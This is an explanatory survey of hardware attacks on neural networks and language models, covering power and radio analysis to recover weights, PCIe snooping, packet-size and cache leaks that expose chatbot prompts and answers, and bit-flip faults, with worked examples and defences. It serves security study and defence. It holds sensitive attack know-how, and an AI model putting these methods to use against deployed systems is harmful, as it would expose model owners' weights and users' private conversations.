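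Power use shows a network's structure more directly. Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor to a GPU's power cable and found that the signal revealed the network's detailed layout. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) includes a recording of radio emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, in which the 16 transformer layers of the language model Llama 3.2 1B appear one after another. The paper is mainly about a different leak, the text that users type and receive.

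### Recognising transformers by power and heat

GPUs also report their power use and temperature to software. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses these readings to attack transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In its threat model, two customers share a GPU that NVIDIA's partitioning technology has divided between them. Each has separate compute and memory, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole GPU, and any user can read them without administrator rights.

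The researchers first ran a small translation model on a laptop GPU. Power use rose to about 6 watts while the model processed the input sentence, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as it generated the translation, because each new word lengthened the text it had to process. A simple image network drew a steady 27.5 watts.

They then tested the A40, a data-centre card. They recorded its power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes while a model ran, and made 100 such recordings per model. They trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. On nine transformers the researchers had built, it always identified the number of attention heads (the parallel units in each layer that relate words to one another) correctly, and it was at least 96 per cent accurate on the number of layers. On eight public language models, it identified the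 right family 89 per cent of the time on average, and 95 per cent at best. Running a large matrix multiplication on the card at the same time barely changed the average.

These results are good for such crude sensors, but the percentages make the test look harder than it was. The classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained on. Four of the eight language models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right about half the time. Meta's family had only two members. A company's unpublished design would not be among the known patterns, so an attacker could at best identify its nearest relative. The method did not recover any model's weights, and the largest models tested had about three billion.

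Even so, the architecture helped with a further attack. Chaudhuri and colleagues built look-alikes of two Google image networks and altered pictures to fool them. Between 83 and 99 per cent of those pictures also fooled the originals. They also trained a substitute for a translation model, which scored 93.5 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning. It's hard to know how much the stolen details contributed to that score, because every substitute they report had the correct number of layers and heads.

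### Testing guesses about a weight

Researchers mostly use *correlation power analysis*, a method from codebreaking, to recover weights from power or radio measurements. It works because a chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles. On the small processors that Batina and colleagues studied, the wires that carry data reset to all 0s before every instruction. Each bit that then changes to a 1 uses energy, so putting 15 (1111 in binary) on the wires takes more energy than putting 8 (1000) on them.

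The attacker gives the model inputs they know and measures the chip each time it multiplies one of them by the secret weight. For every value the weight might have, the attacker calculates what the products would be and counts their 1 bits. Only the right guess should predict the measurements well. Here is a toy case with three inputs and two candidate weights:

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1 bits | Product if the weight is 5 | 1 bits |
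|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |

If the chip's power use is low, low and high, the weight is more likely to be 3. Real measurements are messier, so the attacker calculates a correlation for each guess:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Here h is the predicted number of 1 bits, m is the measured power, and the barred letters are their averages. A correlation near 1 means the two rise and fall together, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated. If the three measurements are 5.1, 4.9 and 8.0, the correlation is 0.998 for a weight of 3 and −0.06 for a weight of 5.

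In the same example, the method cannot distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6. A weight of 6 gives the products 6, 18 and 30, which have two, two and four 1 bits. A weight of 3 gives the same counts, because doubling a binary number only moves its bits one place to the left. To separate the two weights, the attacker has to look at another step, such as when the chip adds the product to a running total. If that total was 1 and the input is 1, a weight of 3 produces 4, which has one 1 bit, and a weight of 6 produces 7, which has three. Batina and colleagues met a similar problem with decimal numbers. They first recovered a weight's digits and found that several candidates fitted about equally well, then chose among them by recovering the weight's sign and scale.

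Correlation power analysis is practical because it can test one weight at a time. Eight weights of 16 bits each have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many to try. Testing them separately takes 8 × 65,536 guesses, or about half a million, which a laptop can check quickly.

Batina and colleagues opened the packaging of an 8-bit processor and held an electromagnetic probe over it. They assumed that weights lay between −5 and 5 and searched in steps of 0.01. With 1,000 measurements they could usually identify the right value, and small errors did little harm. In one test they recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. A more modern 32-bit chip took about twice as many measurements. Once they had the first layer's weights, they could calculate its outputs and use them as the known inputs for attacking the second layer, and so on through the network.

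By the time the work appeared at a conference in 2019, the team had copied a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and roughly 280,000 weights. The original classified 98.16 per cent of the test images correctly, and the copy 98.15 per cent. The team had also copied a small image network that stored its weights as 8-bit numbers. This took up to about 50,000 measurements, and the copy lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

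### Taking the weights from the PCIe connection

An attacker who can open the computer may not need statistics to copy the model. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used a commercial analyser to record the unencrypted PCIe traffic between the CPU and the GPU. They considered a company that sells its model inside a device and charges a yearly licence fee. The buyer's staff have physical access to the device and a financial reason to copy the model.

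Interpreting the recording was the hard part, because NVIDIA doesn't publish how its software formats commands, packets often arrive out of order, and only 1 to 2 per cent of the millions of packets were useful. Zhu and colleagues first ran models they knew to learn which program the GPU uses for each type of layer. They could then rebuild an unknown model from a recording of it processing a single image. This took 5 to 17 minutes across tests of three types of image network on three NVIDIA gaming cards. The copies had the same weights as the originals and the same accuracy on 10,000 test images.

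Hermes reads the weights themselves, so it isn't strictly a side channel. Encrypting the link would therefore stop it, but wouldn't prevent leaks through power use or radio emissions. Model size is less of an obstacle than in power analysis, since a larger model mainly means a longer recording, but the experiments didn't include anything close to a modern language model.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

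A GPU is a harder target for power analysis because it runs many calculations at once. *BarraCUDA* (2023) extended weight recovery to the general-purpose cores of a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras, but the attack required millions of measurements. Language models do most of their multiplication on *tensor cores*, circuits built for matrices, and these run even more calculations in parallel.

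*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from tensor cores for the first time. *BarraCUDA*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, predicted the energy use of one thread and treated the other 31 in its group as noise. But many of those threads multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. *Kraken* adds up the predicted activity of all the threads that share a weight, which makes their energy use part of the signal.

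The prediction also differs from the toy case because GPU results overwrite older values in the chip's registers. Horvath and colleagues therefore counted the bits that change. Replacing 9 (1001) with 15 (1111), for example, changes two. They also combined several moments in each recording, because an image network reuses each weight as its filter moves across the picture.

The researchers tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano, whose silicon is exposed once the cooler is off. An infrared photograph helped them decide where to place the probe. They targeted a two-layer image network and recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in its first layer. The paper gives the average number of measurements as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. When the researchers combined three moments, one of the weights took only about 10,000. They made the task easier by setting three out of every four inputs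 to zero, so that only one unknown weight affected each result.

In their second experiment, the researchers used an antenna to pick up radio emissions from an RTX 4090, a gaming card running Llama 3.2 1B, from 25 centimetres away and from one metre away through a sheet of glass. They fed the model 4,000 different inputs and recorded each one 500 times. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights that contribute to each result, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one of the three matrices they tested, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

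This shows that information about a weight can travel a metre through the air, but it falls far short of stealing a model. An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. Even that figure assumes the attacker can hold the other seven inputs constant; otherwise the attacker must guess all eight weights together. Users of a language model choose words, and the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers that users can't adjust one by one. Horvath and colleagues say the attack isn't yet practical at a distance.

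### Would this work on a large language model?

The most complete copies come from the simplest chips. Researchers recovered roughly 280,000 weights from a microcontroller and 288 from a small GPU with a probe above it. Measurements of a gaming card from a metre away only narrowed single weights to a short list of candidates. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, has about a billion weights. None of these experiments copied a whole language model through its power use or radio emissions, or measured one that was spread over several GPUs.

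Parallel hardware makes the attack harder, but how much harder depends on the design. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) explains that an attacker can average away the power use of neighbouring multipliers if they work on different inputs, because it is then independent of the target's. If the neighbours multiply the same input by other secret weights, their power use rises and falls with that input, so more measurements don't remove it. The paper also reports earlier work in which researchers could attack a highly parallel accelerator only for image filters, and only by setting all inputs but one to zero.

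A data centre adds practical difficulties. Correlation power analysis requires known inputs, but a busy service processes many customers' requests together, and the attacker knows only their own. Recovering each layer after the first also depends on the layers before it, so small mistakes may build up over dozens of layers. If the model is split across eight GPUs, the attacker has to measure all eight. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heavy cooler from a card like the RTX 4090 could damage the card or make it shut down. The subtitle of *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) calls weight extraction by power analysis "harder than you think", which fits the published numbers.

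Defenders should take seriously a shortcut that lets a thief copy some models without recovering all their weights. Many companies adapt a public model instead of training one from scratch. They often use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief who knows the public model needs only the extra weights. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns holds 4.2 million weights, but a typical small LoRA represents the change to it with two 2,048-by-8 matrices, or 32,768 numbers in total. That is still more than a hundred times what *Kraken* recovered from the Jetson, and a model has many such matrices, but the gap between what a thief needs and what has been recovered is much smaller than for a full model.

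For now, a company that puts a small network in a camera or a sensor should assume that a skilled buyer can copy it. An operator of large language models has more reason to worry about a leaked architecture than about someone extracting the weights with an antenna. Anyone close enough to put probes on the operator's servers could probably get the weights faster by recording the PCIe traffic, copying GPU memory as an administrator, or corrupting the GPU's page tables to read another program's memory.

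### Masking, shuffling and noise

*Masking* breaks the link between a weight and the chip's power use. Before each calculation, the chip disguises the weight with a new random number. Suppose the weight is 3 (011) and the random number is 6 (110). Flipping the weight's bits wherever the random number has a 1 gives 5 (101). On the next run, a random number of 1 (001) gives 2 (010). The chip processes the disguised weight and the random number separately and combines them only at the end. Each looks random by itself, so an attacker who counts 1 bits at a single moment learns nothing about the weight.

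The protection is strong, but the design by Dubey and colleagues has a roughly fivefold overhead. Most of their effort went into addition, where carrying a 1 mixes bits from different positions. A faster adder, which took 31 clock cycles instead of 100, reduced the overhead from 5.4 to 4.7 times the unprotected network. They found no leak at any single moment in tests with millions of measurements. Another adder halved the overhead again but leaked after 270,000 measurements, about the same number as the higher average that *Kraken* reports using.

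An attacker can still combine measurements from two moments, one when the chip handles the disguised weight and another when it handles the random number. *Shuffling* makes the right pair harder to find by changing the order of the computations. Dubey and colleagues started each layer at a random neuron. In theory, this multiplies the measurements needed for such an attack by the square of the number of neurons in a layer, a factor of about a million for their network. They tested up to three million measurements and found no leak from pairs of moments. Protecting against combinations of three or four moments requires splitting each secret into more parts. *Double Strike* (2026) describes the resulting overhead as quadratic, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the overhead.

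An attacker who learns the random order can undo shuffling by putting the measurements back in sequence. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) therefore proposes a version of the standard shuffling algorithm that itself resists side channels. It also cites research by Mehta and colleagues on masked neural networks that leaked information through power use when heated, so a mathematically sound design may still leak on a real chip.

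Because of the overhead, some researchers have looked for protection that is specific to neural networks. A network can usually tolerate skipping some of its multiplications, so *MACPruning* (2025) varies which ones the chip skips, and measurements from different runs no longer line up. Less than a year later, *Double Strike* reported breaking defences of this type.

Adding random noise is simpler, but an attacker can reduce it by repeating the measurement. Averaging n recordings cuts random noise by a factor of √n, so the 500 repetitions in *Kraken* reduced it about 22-fold. Making the noise ten times stronger therefore forces the attacker to collect about 100 times as many recordings. That may be enough to protect a device that answers a few questions a day, but a busy server can supply the extra recordings fairly quickly. Ordinary activity from other programs is even less dependable as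 a defence, since it hardly affected the accuracy of *Energon*.

Defending against architecture leaks takes fewer resources. Running the matrix blocks in a random order and making some random changes to the calculation can expand the *Cache Telepathy* shortlist for VGG-16 from 16 designs to about four million. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop a distant antenna from picking up the leak, but not a probe inside the case. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend letting only administrators read a GPU's power and temperature sensors. NVIDIA told them that customers with sensitive workloads, including those who use confidential computing or share a partitioned card, should have these readings switched off. That would prevent another customer from carrying out the *Energon* attack, but a technician could still do so with a $3 sensor on the power cable.

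## Can prompts and answers be read from the hardware or the network?

An attacker doesn't have to steal a chatbot's model to learn what someone asked it. Many attacks on users' text assume a public model whose weights anyone can download. Recovering text also tolerates more errors than recovering weights. If a measurement misses one word in ten, the attacker can give the rest to another language model, which will often guess the missing words from context.

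Language models are exposed to eavesdropping because they produce answers one token at a time, in steps that an outsider can count and time. For each token, the software reads a row of an *embedding table*, which converts the token's number into the list of numbers that the network works with. Another table converts each finished token back into text. The row that the software reads depends on the token. Some newer models also do different amounts of computation for different inputs.

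### Packet sizes and timing

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. To do this, the server sends each token, or each small group of tokens, in its own encrypted message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that the encryption used on the web hides the contents of a message but preserves its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

Suppose a user asks whether to see a doctor about a lump, and the constant is 100 bytes. Each letter, comma or space takes one byte.

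| Answer | Token lengths | Packet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you should go" | 3, 1, 4, 7, 3 | 103, 101, 104, 107, 103 |
| "No, it is harmless" | 2, 1, 3, 3, 9 | 102, 101, 103, 103, 109 |

An observer who expects one of these answers can tell which one was sent from the first packet alone. Without a shortlist, guessing is harder because a two-letter word could be "No", "It" or "We", but each further token narrows the possibilities. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from sequences of token lengths. An abstract posted by IACR (2025), an association of cryptography researchers, also describes recovering token sizes from the encrypted traffic of real services.

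McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. Their attacker could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and records only the size and arrival time of each packet. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent these to 28 commercial models and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering traffic, keeping 20 of the phrasings for testing. They scored each classifier on how well it found the right conversations without raising false alarms, with 100 per cent being perfect. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models.

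McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could detect as many as a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. Their data could not establish this, because it included only 11,716 background questions. Even one false alarm among those questions would correspond to about 85 in a million conversations. If 100 of the million were about money laundering and the observer detected 20, about four out of five flags would be wrong. They advise caution about these projections, and the experiment covered only one topic. However, they expect real attackers to do better with more training data.

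Providers can hide packet sizes in several ways. If the server adds a random 0 to 15 bytes to every packet, the "Yes" packet in the example could be anywhere from 103 to 118 bytes and the "No" packet from 102 to 117, so one packet rarely settles the matter. If the server sends all five tokens together, both answers come to exactly 118 bytes. It can also insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured how far each reduced the classifier's score:

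| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding has a limited effect partly because it averages out. Over 200 packets, the average padding is typically within about a third of a byte of the expected 7.5 bytes, so an observer can still estimate the average token length well. Padding also doesn't hide timing. Batching worked much better on most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, but it makes the text appear in bursts. Fake packets keep the text flowing but require two to three times as much traffic. Making every packet the same size and sending them at a fixed rate would hide much more, but it would use more bandwidth and delay the answer.

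Cloudflare, which carries web traffic and hosts AI models, adopted random padding in March 2024 in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, probably for efficiency. Other providers declined to change anything or had not replied by November 2025. McDonald and Bar Or collected their results before any of the fixes, so the scores don't describe those services now.

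An attacker with only an ordinary account may be able to learn about other users' prompts, because a service replies faster when it can reuse the KV cache from an earlier prompt that began the same way. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zheng and colleagues, who sent trial prompts and used the response times to infer what other users had asked. The remedy is to keep a separate KV cache for each customer, but the service then has to process common instructions again for each one.

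### Watching the processor's cache

Many people run a language model on their own computer to keep their questions private. Nobody can then observe the questions over a network, but other programs on the machine still share the processor's cache. *Cache Telepathy* used this shared cache to work out the sizes of a model's layers. If two programs open the same model file, the operating system usually keeps only one copy in memory. A spy program can then time its own reads of rows in the embedding table, and a fast read suggests that the model has just used that row.

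In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method to recover both prompts and answers. Their spy program needs no special privileges and never contacts the model. It works only if the embedding lookup runs on the CPU, which is the default in most popular programs for running models at home, even when a GPU runs the rest of the model.

The model generates the answer one token at a time, so the attacker sees those tokens in order, with some missing and some false ones mixed in. The prompt's tokens are scrambled because the model processes them together. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to clean up the answer and another to put the prompt back in order, using the recovered answer as a guide.

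They tested models from five families, with 3 to 10 billion weights, on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA gaming card. Compared character by character, the recovered answers matched the originals by 94.8 per cent on average, and the recovered prompts by 82.7 per cent. Long prompts were much harder to reassemble, and the match fell to around a third for prompts of about 200 tokens. They also tried ten programs for running models, and the attack worked on all ten when the model ran on the CPU. With a GPU, it failed only on the one program that did its lookups on the GPU.

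Gao and colleagues recovered 99.9 per cent of prompts, counting a recovered text as a success if its meaning was close enough to the original. In a separate test, they withheld the cache data about the prompt and let the language model guess the prompt from the recovered answer. The success rate fell only from 99.7 to 95.8 per cent, while the character match fell from 76 to 55 per cent. The answer alone apparently reveals most of what a prompt is about, and the cache data about the prompt mainly adds the exact words.

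Context is less helpful for recovering a random secret. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) recovered 80 to 90 per cent of an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service, from a single observation of a model outputting it. For English text, it recovered at most 40 per cent. The model uses so much memory that it quickly pushes old rows out of the cache, and an attacker who watches more rows misses more of them. A key uses a limited set of tokens, so the attacker can watch most of them. If the model repeats the output, the attacker can fill the remaining gaps.

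*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the table that turns tokens back into text. The CPU normally does this conversion even when the whole model runs on a GPU. The attacking program can't share the table with the victim, so it fills the cache with its own data and checks which parts the victim has displaced. It can watch only 64 places in the cache. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has about 32,000 tokens, so on average 500 of them share each place. For Llama 3, which has 128,000 tokens, the average is 2,000. A single observation identified the right token less than 1 per cent of the time, but a language model could often work out the text from a sequence of observations.

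The spy has to run on the same physical processor core as the victim, which many consumer processors allow because each core runs two programs at once. It must also send the model its own prompts to learn which cache patterns go with which tokens. Learning these patterns took 250 unusual prompts and about six minutes, or roughly 7,650 ordinary-looking prompts and three hours.

Weiss and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. On general conversation, between 57 and 87 per cent of full answers passed, depending on the model, software and computer. The judge sometimes passed poor reconstructions, including one about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original began by comparing fibromyalgia with chronic fatigue syndrome. The attack did worse under more realistic conditions. It recovered the opening of 30 per cent of answers from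 OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, compared with 62 per cent in the matching laboratory test.

Each cache attack calls for a different defence:

- **Stop sharing the model file.** This blocks the usual form of the attack by Gao and colleagues. They found that it made loading 17 per cent slower and used nearly 32 per cent more memory when two or more copies of the model ran at once. It doesn't protect the table of letters.
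- **Run one program per core.** This blocks the attack by Weiss and colleagues but can reduce performance by 25 to 35 per cent.
- **Use constant-time lookups.** The software reads every row and keeps only the one it needs, so the cache shows the same pattern for every token. The embedding table of Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 rows of 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, the computer would read about half a gigabyte for each token instead of four kilobytes. The table of letters is far smaller, so this would cost much less there.
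- **Rearrange the table of letters regularly.** This makes the spy's earlier measurements useless, but the spy can take new ones.

Gao and colleagues reported the problem to the software developers and worked with them on fixes. Attackers might still have little reason to use the attack on many home computers, where a malicious program can often open the user's saved conversations directly. Cache attacks matter more when the operating system effectively isolates programs or users from each other, such as on a shared office server.

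### Data left behind in GPU memory

Sometimes an attacker can read another program's data directly instead of inferring it from timing. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw they named LeftoverLocals. GPU cores have a small, fast working area called local memory. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs, so a second program on the same machine could read what the first had left there.

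Sorensen and Khlaaf accurately reconstructed a language model's answer from data it left behind on an AMD gaming card. The model had seven billion weights and left about 181 megabytes during one query. The attacker needed to run a program on the same GPU but didn't need administrator rights. The researchers didn't find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs, which most large AI services use.

Clearing the memory between programs removes this leak because the next program finds only zeros. Apple fixed it in its M3 and A17 chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released updates for some of their products. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory and stops programs from running side by side on the GPU, but an administrator has to switch it on. Older devices that never received an update may still have the flaw. Clearing memory doesn't help against the cache attacks, which measure the victim while it is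 running.

### When different inputs cause different work

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each of these layers and uses six for each token, which cuts the computation by 85 per cent. The choice of experts depends on the token and its context, so it carries information about the text.

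In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) first checked how much the experts' workloads reveal about a prompt. Prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia produced clearly different workloads for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, did so for 85. The attacker can see only how many tokens each expert receives while the model reads a prompt, but can see which experts handle each token while it writes the answer.

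They then measured these patterns from outside the model, on a 12-core AMD processor and an NVIDIA A6000. On the GPU, an NVIDIA profiling tool showed how many threads each expert used, which corresponded exactly to the number of tokens. The attacker needs access to that tool for the GPU attack, or must run on the same core as the victim for the CPU attack, and must also share the victim's model library.

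Ding and colleagues report an attack that inferred patients' private details from prompts with 99.8 per cent success and reconstructed answers with 92.8 per cent success. The prompts were synthetic health records that another language model had rewritten as ordinary text, and the attacker chose among 116 possible illnesses. Real patients describe their problems less predictably, so these figures probably overstate what the attack would achieve in a clinic.

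Running every expert for every token would hide the choice of experts but lose the 85 per cent saving. Restricting the profiling tool to administrators adds much less overhead and would stop an attacker from counting tokens this way. But Ding and colleagues could still work out which experts a GPU had used from memory access times, with an error rate of 3.4 per cent. The problem may extend to other ways of skipping calculations. *SparSEEty* (2026) deals with extracting tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity, which generally means leaving out calculations that contribute little to the result.

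Other models don't store an entry for every token. They keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation, called the *recurrent state*, and update it with each new token. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, point out that deleting a private fact from the visible conversation doesn't remove its influence on this summary. In a mixture-of-experts model, the summary can affect which experts the model uses for later text, and therefore how much power the GPU draws.

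The researchers tested this on a partitioned NVIDIA A100, where, as in *Energon*, an ordinary account could read the whole card's power use. From those readings, they could infer the age of the person who had written the earlier, private text, even though the model was now processing only public text. The people were synthetic, and besides a rented partition, the attacker needed a service that let them add repeated public requests to the victim's session and calibrate the measurements there. Switching off those readings, as NVIDIA already recommends, would block this attack. A service should also erase the recurrent state when a session ends, just as it should clear GPU memory.

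Models that accept pictures can leak information through their running time. Older models, such as LLaVA v1.5, resized every picture to the same square, so each took about the same amount of work. Newer models cut a picture into tiles that suit its shape and add a small view of the whole picture. A tall phone photograph typically becomes three pieces, and a square document becomes five.

Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, found that square pictures took about 2.3 times as long to process as tall or wide ones. The difference was often tens of seconds, so any program on the computer could detect it from how busy the processor was. In a test with 250 synthetic images per category, running time separated square from rectangular pictures perfectly. Because shape alone doesn't reveal much, they also measured cache activity, which helped distinguish detailed pictures such as X-rays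 from sparse text documents, though this signal weakened on a processor with a larger cache. Processing every picture as if it had the maximum number of tiles would hide the shape, but they found that the overhead was substantial.

### Radio emissions from a small computer

An attacker who can put a probe next to the computer doesn't need to run any software on it. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded the radio emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B. They focused on the last step before each token, when the model multiplies 2,048 internal numbers by a large table to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Those numbers depend on the word the model is about to write and on the text before it.

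They chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression", and made the model say "hello" followed by one of them. They collected 120,750 recordings and turned each into an image of how its frequencies changed over time. An image-recognition network identified the word correctly 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. When trained on only 250 recordings per word, it was still right 89 per cent of the time. Networks that worked on the raw signal were right only 5 to 7 per cent of the time.

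To go beyond a fixed list, they trained another network to reconstruct the 2,048 internal numbers and calculate the most likely token from them. For words it had seen in training, the right token ranked first 94.3 per cent of the time. For 25 new words, the right token was among the top 100 candidates in 67 per cent of recordings but never in the top five, which might suggest a subject but isn't accurate enough to read a sentence.

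Alhalawani and colleagues also used the reconstructed numbers to guess the user's prompt. They recovered the secret word in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 cases, but this was easier than guessing a whole prompt because every prompt was the same apart from that word. They also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed, using an electrical signal from the computer to mark the right moment in each recording, and taking the test recordings from the same collection as the training ones. A real attacker would have to deal with changing speeds, find the right moment unaided, and train on a different copy of the device.

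They suggest metal shielding, shuffling and masking, the same defences that protect weights. A clinic that keeps such a device at its reception desk could also lock it in a metal case, since the probe has to sit right next to the circuit board.

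## What does one wrong bit do to a model?

Unlike a side channel, a fault can change a model's answers, because it alters one of the numbers used to compute them. The effect ranges from nothing visible to a chatbot that writes only gibberish, depending mostly on which bit changes and what the model uses that number for.

### How a computer stores a weight

Many language models store each weight in 16-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. For ordinary numbers, the computer combines them like this:

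value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses 0.5 as an example. Its exponent field is 01110, which is binary for 14, and its fraction is zero, so its value is 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
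| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.500488 |

The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Most weights are between −2 and 2, and every number in that range has a 0 in that position. If the weight is between 1 and 2, however, the flip changes the exponent field to 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), an error value. Any sum that includes a NaN is also a NaN.

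Another common format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits and only seven fraction bits. The same flip in bfloat16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that language models recovered from random errors best with integers, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

Developers often convert weights to 8-bit integers to save memory, a step called quantisation. The top bit of such an integer counts as −128, and the others count as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125, while flipping its lowest bit gives 2. The software multiplies the integer by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the top-bit flip changes the weight from 0.03 to −1.25. The error is large, but no flip in the integer can take this weight outside the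 range from −1.28 to 1.27.

### How one error spreads, and why most don't

Suppose a weight jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 and its input is 0.1. Its contribution to the neuron's output rises from 0.05 to about 3,277. The error then passes to every neuron in the next layer that uses this output.

Language models also rescale the values between layers, usually by dividing them by a kind of average size. If a layer has 2,048 values of about 1 and one of them becomes 3,277, that average rises to about 72. Rescaling then shrinks the other 2,047 values to about 0.014, which wipes out most of their information. The damage can also grow from token to token. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) points out that an error in one step can influence every later token, because the model's output becomes part of its input.

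Most random flips do far less damage, partly because only one bit in 16 is the top exponent bit. Huang and colleagues injected single errors into the calculations of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model that normally correctly answers 84 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions. Errors in the top exponent bit cut this to 63 per cent, but errors in any other position left it above 80. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 32-bit values inside GPU programs, where flips in the lowest 13 bits were almost harmless and the top two bits were the most sensitive.

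Later layers can also dampen an error. Huang and colleagues found that errors did the most harm in the last three or four of a model's roughly 30 blocks, where few layers remain to dampen them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a flipped bit in one expert's weights has no effect on answers the model produces without using that expert.

Across 13 tests, Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 65.5 per cent without errors, 64.0 with one random bit flip in a weight, and 61.9 with two flips in the same weight. A few cases are much worse than these averages. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped about one bit in 3,300 at random in a model with 125 million weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 damaged it severely.

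### Choosing the worst bits

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs very few of them. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed this for ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Their search repeatedly estimated how much each flip would increase the network's errors, tested the most promising flips and kept the most damaging. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

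In VGG-16, another image network, Rakin and colleagues did much more damage by flipping bits in the first layer than in the last. Twenty flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10 per cent, while 20 in the last left it at 85 per cent. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where the last blocks were the most fragile. This may be because VGG-16 lacks *residual connections*, links that carry earlier values past a layer unchanged, which help language models absorb an early error. It may also be because Rakin and colleagues chose their flips to do as much harm as possible.

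Guo and colleagues found single bit flips that ruined seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, although researchers had once hoped that the models' size would protect them. One flip cut the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on a multiple-choice exam from 77 per cent to zero. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The researchers tested the 100 most promising of the model's roughly 237 billion bits and found 40 that could each push its score below 25 per cent when flipped. The accuracy figures are the best of three runs and rest on only 100 questions each, but a fall from 77 per cent to zero is too large to be due to the choice of questions.

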